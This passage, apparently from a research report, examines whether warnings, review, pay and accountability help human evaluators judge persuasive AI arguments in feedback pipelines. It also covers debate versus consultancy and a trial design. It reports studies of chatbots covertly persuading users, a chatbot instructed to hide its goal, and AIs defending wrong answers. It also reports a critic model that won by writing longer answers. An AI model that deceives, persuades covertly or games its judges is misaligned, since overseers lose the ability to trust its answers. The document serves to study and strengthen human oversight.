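Even if the newer analysis is right, its result doesn't apply to a one-line warning. Players spend several minutes learning particular techniques and can then check whether a post uses them. In their experiment, Clayton and colleagues told people only that some of what they were about to see might be misleading, which gave them a reason to doubt every headline without helping them tell which ones were misleading.

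Practice with feedback may help most with the errors that suspicion causes. In later experiments, researchers added exercises to Bad News and a similar game, Harmony Square. In these exercises, players judged items and found out whether they were right. They became better at telling true from false than players of the ordinary versions, mainly because they recognised more of the real news.

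## Warning people about arguments written by AI

A notice about an AI's argument can tell readers that an AI wrote it, that its purpose is to persuade them, or that it may be false. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot makers to let people know that they are talking to an AI. Researchers have tried all three kinds of notice, with very different results.

### Labelling text as the work of an AI

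In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, to give a label the best chance of making a difference. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, others read that it was a human policy expert, and the rest read nothing about the author.

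The messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and labelling them as written by AI made little difference. Support rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one (95% range from 2.9 less to 0.8 more), and 0.1 points more than with no label. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but that group thought the message just as accurate as the other groups did and was just as willing to share it.

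The label may have been too favorable to the AI, since it called the model an expert. The researchers had also corrected any factual errors in the messages, so readers who became more suspicious had none to find. The experiment therefore shows that such a label doesn't make people resist the messages, but it can't show whether the label would help them notice a mistake.

Some earlier studies did find that people rated arguments lower when they were labeled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. In another, disclosing AI authorship mattered little if the message suited the reader's personality. The findings may differ partly because researchers measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political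 message don't necessarily match how much it changes their opinions.

People may even be easier to persuade in conversation when they believe they are talking to an AI. Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to another participant and others to an AI, but a language model wrote every reply. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino thinks this is because people see little point in arguing with something whose position they believe is fixed. He gives no figures, but Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a similar result, in which people were more open to an opposing message if they believed it came from an AI.

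Evaluators always know that an AI wrote the answers they evaluate. If they react as Tomaino's participants did, knowing this could make them less inclined to object, and objecting is a large part of their job.

### Disclosing technique and purpose

Political campaigns can choose advertisements to suit a person's personality, a practice called microtargeting. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested a pop-up that warned people about it. They used a language model to estimate how much each of a set of political advertisements that had run on Facebook in the UK would appeal to people who are open to new experiences. They then recruited people who had scored in the top or bottom 30% on openness.

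In three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 people, each participant rated ten advertisements that matched their personality and five that didn't. Five of the matching advertisements came with a pop-up that stayed on the screen until the participant closed it. In the last two studies, the pop-up warned that the advertisement appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

Matching advertisements scored between 0.15 and 0.22 points higher than the others on a five-point scale of persuasiveness. The pop-up lowered the scores of matching advertisements by 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06 points, and only the last of these differed reliably from zero. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had practically no effect, but their test counts any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible. That threshold is generous. The whole advantage of targeting was 0.149 points in one of the studies,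 so a pop-up could have removed most of it and still been counted as having practically no effect. Still, the best estimates are that the pop-up removed between 12% and 37% of the advantage, so it probably left most of it in place.

The participants rated how persuasive the advertisements seemed, but didn't report whether their own opinions had changed. It also isn't obvious why a warning that an advertisement was tailored to them should put people off. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants may have read the pop-up as confirmation that the advertisement suited them.

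Telling people what the sender wants has had a much larger effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent label before the conversation and a banner throughout it, both marking the content as AI-generated. The third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to conceal its goal.

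Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label told people nothing new, since at least 98% of each group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The instructions did tell people something new, and the group that saw them reported more counterarguing and felt more manipulated than the group that saw only the label, but was not reliably angrier. That fits the counterarguing explanation of forewarning better than the theory of reactance, although people answered these questions only after giving their opinions. The experiment didn't test the parts of the notice separately, so learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose might be enough by itself to put most people on guard.

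A vaguer warning also cut persuasion by about half. In Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with an AI that tried to change their views. Some first read that language models make honest mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% range from 37% to 60%). Because the text covered both the AI's purpose and its accuracy, either part could have caused the reduction.

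Warning people is an improvement only if the argument whose effect it halves is bad. The topics in these experiments, such as housing policy and family values, have reasonable arguments on both sides, so nobody can say whether the warned participants were right to resist. Orchinik and Rand write that future work should aim to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general. They found that the warning did not reliably reduce people's overall trust in AI, but a person can trust AI in general and still discount everything one chatbot tells her.

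Good evidence may still persuade people who have been warned. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in the ordinary version, and by 9.1 points when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. It fell by only 3.8 points when the AI was told to persuade without facts or reasoning. However, only 132 people received the warning, and the 95% range for its effect runs from 6.1 points less persuasion to 2.5 points more. The warning is unlikely to have halved the AI's effect, but this experiment doesn't quite rule that out.

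AI can also argue for conspiracy theories. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. When the AI was allowed to lie, it could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the true side had no consistent advantage. Giving the same warning before both kinds of conversation would show whether it makes people resist the false case more than the true one.

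### How persuasive AI has become

People who receive a warning therefore still change their minds, and AI can now have a large effect on what people think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and others, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI persuaded people more than the experts did, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

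The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. More information makes an evaluator's task harder because there are more claims to check, and a warning that some of them may be false doesn't reduce that number.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared hidden with open persuasion among 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage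 points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

These figures don't show that warnings are useless, or that openness makes an AI more persuasive, because no two groups had the same conversation with and without a warning. The open conversation was about the policy from start to finish, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for the user to mention it, so people probably met far more argument in the open conversation. The experiment does show that people can change their minds a great deal in a conversation that is open about its aim.

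The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the effects found in studies have not appeared outside them. This offers an evaluator little reassurance, because she has to read the argument, while most people can close the window when a chatbot starts to lecture them.

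### A persuader who may be defending a wrong answer

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used quiz questions, which have correct answers, unlike political opinions. In it, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, drawn from trivia, misleading problems and forecasts, and earned a reward for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted about each question with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

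The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that what the partner told them "may or may not be helpful". They could not search the web, so they were in a similar position to a paid evaluator who has been given a general warning and cannot look anything up.

The table shows how often they answered correctly. The last two columns are rough estimates from those averages, counting any choice of the persuader's answer as acceptance. People working alone, who never heard the persuader, would still choose its answer 70.2% of the time when it was right and 29.8% when it was wrong.

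| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.09 | −0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.06 | −0.40 |

Talking to the AI made people more willing to accept what it told them, as the falling criterion shows, but no better at telling when it was right. Its bad advice cancelled out the benefit of its good advice. In a second experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, the same calculation gives a sensitivity of 1.18 with the AI and 1.37 without it, so those conversations may also have somewhat harmed people's judgment.

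Every quiz taker with a persuader received the same notice, so the experiment can't show whether the notice helped. Even with both the notice and a reward, many people still followed wrong suggestions. Experience may have helped more than the notice, because people followed Claude's wrong suggestions less often as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their acceptance of its right suggestions didn't fall reliably. After staying at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, people followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Liu and colleagues infer that people learned to discount an unreliable source. Part of this difference could instead arise because people who know enough to catch one error will probably catch others too.

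### One adviser or two opponents

AI safety researchers use the term "consultancy" for an arrangement in which a judge hears a single adviser who may be defending a wrong answer. The judge knows that some of what she hears may be false, but the adviser has no reason to tell her which part. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers, so each has a strong reason to point out the other's false claims.

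The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) asked participants about a passage they had not read in full, and gave them one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, both written by people. Reading the arguments didn't make participants more accurate, though reading well-chosen extracts from the passage did.

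Longer exchanges have worked better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used questions about passages, and the judges saw only the short extracts that the debaters quoted. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after consultancies, in which a single adviser defended the right answer half the time. The researchers compared human debaters with the weaker AI debaters of the time and found signs that greater skill makes debate more accurate but consultancy less accurate, because nobody rebuts an adviser who is defending the wrong answer.

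In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had AI systems debate the answers to questions about a passage. Human judges of these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the passage nor a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately with a debate than with a single AI adviser. Many of these people already had strong beliefs about COVID-19.

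The reading tasks suit debate unusually well because a quotation from the passage can often settle the question. If two AIs disagree about whether a proof is valid, a judge who can't follow the proof may not be able to follow the objection either. In a debate, the opponent will also raise plausible objections to a correct answer. The AI debaters in these experiments were much weaker than today's models, and the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained against an AI judge learned to win by writing more. Whether length would also sway human judges is an important question for anyone who wants to use debate on current systems.

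### General and specific warnings

Suppose an evaluator is checking AI summaries of court rulings, and her employer tells her that 30% of them contain a serious mistake. Bayes's rule shows how much this helps her:

odds that a summary is wrong, after reading = odds before reading × (how often wrong summaries look like this ÷ how often right ones do)

The warning puts the odds that a summary is wrong, before she reads it, at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If she can judge only fluency, and the AI writes its wrong summaries as fluently as its right ones, the fraction in brackets is 1. Each summary is then still 30% likely to be wrong after she has read it. She will be right 70% of the time if she accepts them all, and less often if she rejects some on a hunch. A general warning gives her a reason to change her criterion but doesn't help her improve her sensitivity. It can still help if she knows how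 to check a summary and hasn't been bothering to.

Now suppose the employer adds that the wrong summaries often cite rulings that don't exist. Say that 60% of wrong summaries and 2% of right ones contain a citation she can't find. If a summary contains one, the odds that it is wrong rise thirtyfold, which makes it 93% likely to be wrong. If she can find every citation, the chance of a mistake falls to 15%. The specific warning helps her more than the general one because she now knows what to look for to distinguish wrong summaries from right ones.

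No experiment has yet properly compared general and specific warnings about AI text. Orchinik and Rand's second experiment compared a general warning with one they call specific, and the two reduced persuasion by almost the same amount (3.2 and 3.5 points). But the specific warning added only which side the AI would take, which most people could have worked out from its first reply, and didn't describe any type of error. Research on misinformation cited by Carrella and colleagues found that general and specific warnings both reduce people's reliance on false information but don't eliminate it. The best evidence for specific warnings is indirect and comes from games and videos that teach people to recognise particular manipulation techniques.

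A specific warning can also mislead. In the example, 40% of the wrong summaries contain no false citation, and an evaluator who has just looked up eleven genuine rulings may feel she has finished checking. The warning goes out of date, too. If the developer trains the AI on her verdicts, it may stop inventing rulings long before it stops misreading them. Once only 5% of wrong summaries contain a false citation, a summary that passes the check is still 29% likely to be wrong. An evaluator who remembers the old figure will think the risk is half that.

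## Choosing and testing motivators for a feedback pipeline

A feedback pipeline is the process by which a company collects evaluators' judgments, checks them and uses them to train an AI system. A warning about invented rulings helps only if a person still reads the summaries, and AI graders now do much of that reading. The company can motivate only the people who remain, and their contracts, pay and anonymity limit how it can do so.

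### Who gives the feedback

AI developers find many of their evaluators through other firms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, workers from "data work platforms" choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the models misbehave. At OpenAI, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and criticise the replies, partly to make them less sycophantic (Cox, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, 2026). An internal document described in Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors. Users also give feedback through the thumbs buttons, which Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists among its sources of user data.

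Mercor, one of the firms that supply evaluators, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $130 each. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workforce as a mix of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs elsewhere and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

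*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese news report from 凤凰网, follows a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya. An AI interviewed her for Mercor, and her contract required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours, and other workers later reviewed the results. Managers called the customer "the client" and never explained what the project was for. Work stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled the project a few days later.

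Mercor knew who Katya was, but she didn't know whose AI she was training. Tetlock's participants thought in more complex ways when they didn't know their audience's views, but they expected that audience to question them. Workers monitored by software don't have to defend their verdicts to it.

Raters in academic studies are often more anonymous. For *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (2026), researchers hired 31 people online, collected no names or email addresses, and paid them $11 an hour. They also required at least 30 seconds per item, which prevents the fastest clicking but not much else.

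Professional work pays more. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) showed 4,968 openings, 96% of them remote, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. For law, medicine and finance, the same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* gives $24 an hour at the worst-paying platform and $300 at the best. Workers earn these rates for their time, whether or not their verdicts are right. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists low wages, time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among American data workers' complaints.

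The number of people who judge each item also varies. HelpSteer3 used three to five, but Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that the usual mathematics of reward models treats one judgment per pair as enough. Wang and colleagues required judges to have a relevant degree for scientific questions and work experience for programming.

Companies have also differed in whether they select evaluators who agree with them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that in 2022 OpenAI chose evaluators partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a rough minimum of 75%, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they didn't filter workers by agreement, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025). OpenAI's method suits a company that wants evaluators to apply its preferences, but evaluators also learn from it what their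 audience thinks. Both companies' practices may have changed since 2022.

### What people still judge

Automatic checks have replaced people where a test can show whether an answer is correct. A computer can run a program or compare the result of a calculation with a known answer. A correct result doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, so some developers combine these checks with rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer, as *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes. For a question about a child's fever, a doctor might write that the answer should ask the child's age and shouldn't recommend aspirin. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses such lists in training to score answers that no automatic test can mark.

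AI can write the rubrics too. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write a rubric and another to judge by it, and rewards both for matching recorded preferences. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model writes five candidate rubrics for each pair of answers that already has a preference label, and the researchers keep only the rubrics that support the label. This removes rubrics that make no sense, but if the label favours a persuasive wrong answer, it would also remove any rubric that exposed the error.

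AI judges also set their thresholds differently from people. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three raters paid about $18 an hour decided whether facts about a user were relevant to that user's request. They said yes about 20% of the time, while AI judges said yes 40 to 60% of the time. The AI judges seem to have been more lenient, but without a known answer for each case, nobody can say who was better at telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones. AI judges can also give in to pressure. When Wu pressed a set of older models to change their verdicts, the median model did so 91.4% of the time.

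People therefore still judge arguments at several points. They compare answers to questions that no program can mark, write the criteria that AI graders apply, review other evaluators' work, and check the graders. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), for instance, 247 people checked an AI scorer that looked for persuasion, coercion and false claims in 300 transcripts. They agreed with 75% of its yes-or-no answers. When the researchers read some of the disagreements, they found that the scorer tended to follow the examples in its instructions, which were broader than the definitions, while the people followed the definitions. Only 53 transcripts had a second human rater, and those pairs of raters agreed on 73% of the questions.

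Some of these jobs matter more than others. An evaluator who misses an exception in tenancy law spoils one comparison, but if she leaves the same exception out of a rubric, an AI grader may reward 10,000 answers that also omit it. A company with a limited budget for motivators should probably spend it on rubric writers and reviewers before spending any on ordinary comparisons.

It is also worth spending more money on close comparisons than on easy ones. Wu trained reward models on human preferences after swapping some of the labels. Swapping the 30% of labels that a reward model rated clearest left most of the signal intact, while swapping the 30% it rated closest removed nearly all of it.

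### Comparing the motivators

No known published trial has tested these motivators on AI feedback, so the expected effects in the table are predictions based on other tasks, such as mazes, murder trials and student exams. Again, d′ is sensitivity and c is the criterion. The changes that seem most worth trying come first.

| Change | Expected effect on d′ and c | Cost | Main way of failing | Evidence |
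|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record reasons before choosing | d′ may rise a little; c about the same | Almost nothing where evaluators already write reasons, otherwise a few minutes per item | Evaluators decide first and fill in the reasons afterwards | Weak: experiments on opinions, without right answers |
| Warn about a specific kind of error | d′ rises for that error; c may become stricter | A minute to read, plus regular audits to keep it current | Evaluators stop looking after the named check | Indirect: training in spotting manipulation |
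| Announce a review by someone whose preferred answer is unknown | d′ rises for errors that careful reading reveals; little change in c | About 20% more labour to review one item in ten | Irrelevant details gain weight, or evaluators guess the reviewer's taste | Moderate for careful thought, weak for accuracy |
| Pay for accuracy on checkable items | d′ rises where a check exposes the error; c follows the pay rule | Bonuses and the preparation of test items | Evaluators work longer and give the same verdicts | Moderate, with clear limits |
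| Make one person responsible for an item | d′ may rise a little; c could move either way | Little money, but some people may refuse | Evaluators play safe or please the model's makers | Moderate for effort, poor for finding errors |
| Explain what the work is for | No reliable change in either | A few minutes | People do more work of the same quality | One large experiment on a simple task |
| Give a general warning | d′ about the same; c becomes stricter | A few seconds | Evaluators reject sound answers | Good for reduced persuasion, poor for discernment |

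The general warning is the easiest motivator to use, but it comes last because it seems likely to make people stricter without making them better at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

Having raters record their reasons before they choose is the first motivator to try, because it takes little effort to set up and does little harm if it fails. A company that collects ratings before reasons, as NVIDIA's guidelines did, would only have to reverse the order.

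Wu's experiment shows that a reason given after a choice can reveal little about why the person made it. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then justified each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants didn't object to 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. When comparing explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star, one participant chose the answer that traced the name to the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

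The justification page no longer showed both answers, which made the swap harder to see, and 40% of the participants showed some sign of noticing something. But the reasons they gave for swapped answers were as long, and took as long to write, as the reasons they gave for their real answers. A reviewer reading such reasons can't tell whether those reasons influenced the choice.

Wu suggests asking evaluators to state their criteria before they commit themselves, but didn't test the idea. A company could ask for the criteria even earlier, before the evaluator opens either answer. For a question about whether a tenant can keep a dog, she might write that a good answer must mention the lease, local law and the rules on assistance animals. She could then check both answers against criteria she hadn't taken from either. This only works if she knows enough about tenancies to write the list.

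A specific warning ranks next because it gives evaluators something to look for and the audits it depends on are useful anyway. Each month, specialists could examine a random sample of accepted answers, count the errors of each kind, and replace the warning when the most common kind changes.

Review by someone whose preferred answer the evaluator can't guess has better support from psychology, but it takes more labour. If each item takes an evaluator ten minutes, ten items take 100 minutes. Having a reviewer spend ten minutes on one of those items and then discuss it with the evaluator for five adds 20 minutes of paid time, since both people are paid for the discussion. The added cost may be lower where companies already employ reviewers. The reviewers Cox describes look for signs that an evaluator used AI, such as repetitive wording or very fast work, and they could also ask the evaluator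 how she reached her verdict.

The reviewer has to know the subject. She should have no connection with the team that built the model, and should not reveal which answer she prefers until the evaluator has explained her verdict. She should sometimes question verdicts she thinks are right, because if she questions only mistakes, the evaluator will take any question as a hint to change her mind.

The size of the bonus needed to encourage accuracy depends heavily on how the company pays for the rest of the work. An evaluator on an hourly wage loses no money by checking a source, so a modest bonus may be enough. An evaluator paid per item loses time she could spend earning money on other items. If she earns $50 an hour, five minutes of checking costs her about $4.17. Suppose the company hides one checkable item among every ten, 30% of the hidden answers are wrong, and a check always finds the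 error. A bonus of *b* for each hidden item she gets right is then worth an extra 0.1 × 0.3 × *b* to her whenever she checks an item instead of accepting the answer. To cover her time, *b* has to be about $139. A company that pays by the item would do better to pay by the hour.

Making one person responsible for an item addresses a problem that evaluators describe. One contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, and doubted that it mattered much because "there are hundreds of other people also rating". A company can respond by telling each evaluator that it will trace each verdict to her and may ask her about it.

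She doesn't need to show her name to the model's makers. Signing could make her more lenient, as it seems to have made journal reviewers. A private code that only the review team can match to her keeps most of the accountability and avoids some of the pressure to be lenient.

Explaining the purpose of the work ranks low because it made people label more images without reliably labelling them better. Mercor's managers also couldn't have told Katya much about the purpose without revealing more about the client. But they could have told her that somebody would use her work. That might at least prevent the drop in care that Chandler and Kapelner found when people thought their work would be thrown away.

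### Combinations that make judgment worse

Combining two motivators can do more harm than using either alone. The clearest risk is pairing a general warning with high stakes, since Petty and Cacioppo's warning made students resist mainly when the policy would affect them. A warned evaluator who could lose a $100 bonus may hunt for faults and find some even in sound answers, especially long ones.

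The pay rule can make this worse. If the company pays only for errors caught, she can earn every bonus by rejecting everything. It should pay the same for recognising a right answer as for rejecting a wrong one. If half the hidden test answers are wrong but only one in 50 ordinary answers is, the bonus will also make her too suspicious of ordinary answers, and her verdicts on them will get worse.

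Agreement scores combine badly with almost any other motivator. An evaluator who earns a bonus for matching the majority and must justify her verdict to a reviewer has two reasons to pick the answer that sounds best. Accountability also works badly with long answers, because people who expect to explain themselves give weight to irrelevant details, as the students did with Robert's tennis. Before adding a review, a company could cap the length of answers or have software hide everything but the disputed claims.

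Insecure work also changes the effect of accountability. Katya's first project vanished within days, and contractors told Cox that firms dismissed people for using AI. An evaluator who fears losing her income may treat a reviewer's question as an accusation and defend a verdict she has begun to doubt. She should be able to change her verdict during the review without losing pay.

Other pairs of motivators should work better together. With a specific warning, evaluators know which check to make, and paying them for accuracy gives them a reason to make it. If evaluators write down their reasons before they choose, a reviewer has something more useful to discuss than a defence written afterwards.

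None of these combinations can give evaluators expertise or time they lack. In HelpSteer3, an average conversation ran to about 2,600 characters and each of the two answers to about 1,700. That is roughly 1,000 words per item, which takes four minutes to read at an ordinary pace. An evaluator with a target of five minutes per item has one minute left to find the error, however large the bonus. NVIDIA's guidelines also told evaluators to skip requests for medical, legal and financial advice. A company that wants judgments on those subjects has to hire people qualified to make them.

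### A trial, step by step

A company can run a small test to find out whether its evaluators lack motivation or ability. It can give a few of them twice as much time, access to sources and a specialist to consult, then see whether they catch more errors. If they do, more time and support may help more than any motivator. If even these evaluators can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the company needs different people or better tools. If evaluators without this extra support miss errors they could easily have found in the time they had, it makes sense to test motivators.

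1. **Collect questions with settled answers.** Two specialists answer each question independently, and the company keeps those on which they agree and can point to proof. It shouldn't choose items on which ordinary raters nearly all agree. Researchers did so for the four test questions in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), but they only wanted to check that people understood the task.

2. **Write a persuasive case for both answers.** A current AI model argues for the right answer to each question and, separately, for a wrong one, under the same instructions and word limit. Some of the wrong cases should contain an error that a quick check exposes, such as an invented source. Others should have a flaw in the reasoning. A pilot group then judges them, and the company drops wrong cases that almost nobody accepts.

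3. **Hide the planted answers in ordinary work.** Each evaluator judges 20 right and 20 wrong ones over several days and never sees both cases for the same question. The company tells everyone beforehand that it studies how people judge answers, and lets them opt out without losing work. It keeps the planted answers out of the training data.

4. **Randomise people.** Someone who has read a warning on Monday will still be suspicious on Tuesday, so each evaluator has to stay in one group. The groups also need separate chat channels. Contractors already post examples on Slack to ask one another whether AI wrote them, and a warning would spread the same way.

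5. **Change one thing.** The comparison group gets the same pay, time limit and answers, but no motivator. In a trial of reasons before choosing, the comparison group should write equally long reasons afterwards, so that the only difference is the order.

6. **Record more than the verdict.** The company logs each acceptance or rejection, the time spent, every tie and skip, and who leaves. It analyses everyone it assigned to a group, including people who quit, because a motivator that drives careless people away would otherwise look as if it had made them careful.

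7. **Compare d′ and c.** The company decides before the trial how large a rise in d′ would justify the cost. It also looks separately at the errors a quick check would expose and the flaws in reasoning, since most of these motivators should help more with the former.

8. **Test the trained reward model.** A company could find that its evaluators improved and its reward model didn't. It should train one reward model on each group's ordinary judgments and test both on the planted pairs. A standard accuracy score may miss the difference. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

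### How many evaluators a trial needs

Suppose evaluators now accept 45% of wrong answers, and the company wants to detect a fall to 35%. The usual standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the fall is real. The number of judgments of wrong answers that each group needs is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.45 − 0.35)² ≈ 373

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the verdicts vary by chance, and the last one is the size of the fall.

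The formula assumes that every judgment is independent. But 20 judgments by one gullible person tell the company less than one judgment each by 20 people. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from lasting differences between evaluators. If it is 0.05, and each evaluator judges 20 wrong answers, the company has to multiply 373 by

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

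Each group therefore needs about 727 judgments, or 37 evaluators. Each evaluator should judge 40 planted answers, half of them right. The 0.05 is an assumption that the pilot should check. If the true figure were 0.15, each group would need 72 evaluators.

Thirty-seven evaluators per group is enough to detect that people accept fewer wrong answers, but not to show whether they have become more discerning or only stricter. Suppose evaluators initially accept 85% of right answers. If a motivator makes them more discerning and that rate holds, d′ rises from 1.16 to 1.42. If it only makes them stricter, d′ doesn't change and they accept about 78% of right answers. By a standard approximation, assuming the same clustering for right and wrong answers, a trial with 37 evaluators per group has only about a 43% chance of detecting that rise in d′. An 80% chance requires about 90 per group, or about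 113 if a fifth of them are likely to leave.

The larger trial is still affordable. At ten minutes per answer and $50 an hour, each evaluator would cost about $333 for 40 planted answers, so two groups of 90 evaluators would cost roughly $60,000 in wages. Mercor pays its contractors that much in about 22 minutes. Preparing the questions would cost extra, especially in subjects where specialists charge $300 an hour.

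A company that wants to test five motivators at once needs larger groups, because with five comparisons one motivator may well appear to work by chance. Starting with one or two from the top of the table would be better. Testing whether two motivators work badly together also takes more people, since detecting an interaction requires about four times as many evaluators as detecting a single motivator's effect of the same size.

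### Signs of failure

Most failures should show up in the trial's own records, if someone looks for them.

| Sign | Likely reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators accept fewer answers of both kinds, and d′ stays flat | They have become stricter | Replace a general warning with a specific one, and pay equally for both kinds of correct verdict |
| Evaluators accept more answers of both kinds | They think someone wants the model to do well | Bring in a reviewer from outside the model's team |
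| Time rises, and d′ stays flat | They lack knowledge, tools or a useful method | Stop paying for effort, and try specialists or better sources |
| They catch the error in the warning but miss others | They stop after one check | Vary the warning, and plant errors it doesn't mention |
| Ties and skips increase | They are avoiding hard decisions | Ask for a reason for each one, and send those items to a specialist |
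| Reasons become longer, faster and more alike | A chatbot is writing them | Ask for evidence that a reviewer can check, and discuss a few items in person |
| More people leave one group | The motivator is unpleasant or costs them money | Ask them why, and pay for the extra time |
| d′ rises on old test items but not on new ones | They have learned the test | Retire the old items, and keep new ones secret |
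| The gain disappears after a few weeks | The novelty has worn off | Show evaluators the errors they missed, and test again |

The last two rows need a longer trial than most companies would choose to run. A company can get the same information more cheaply by introducing a successful motivator for all but a randomly chosen tenth of its evaluators. If the two groups catch the same share of new errors after three months, the company can stop paying for the bonus or the review.
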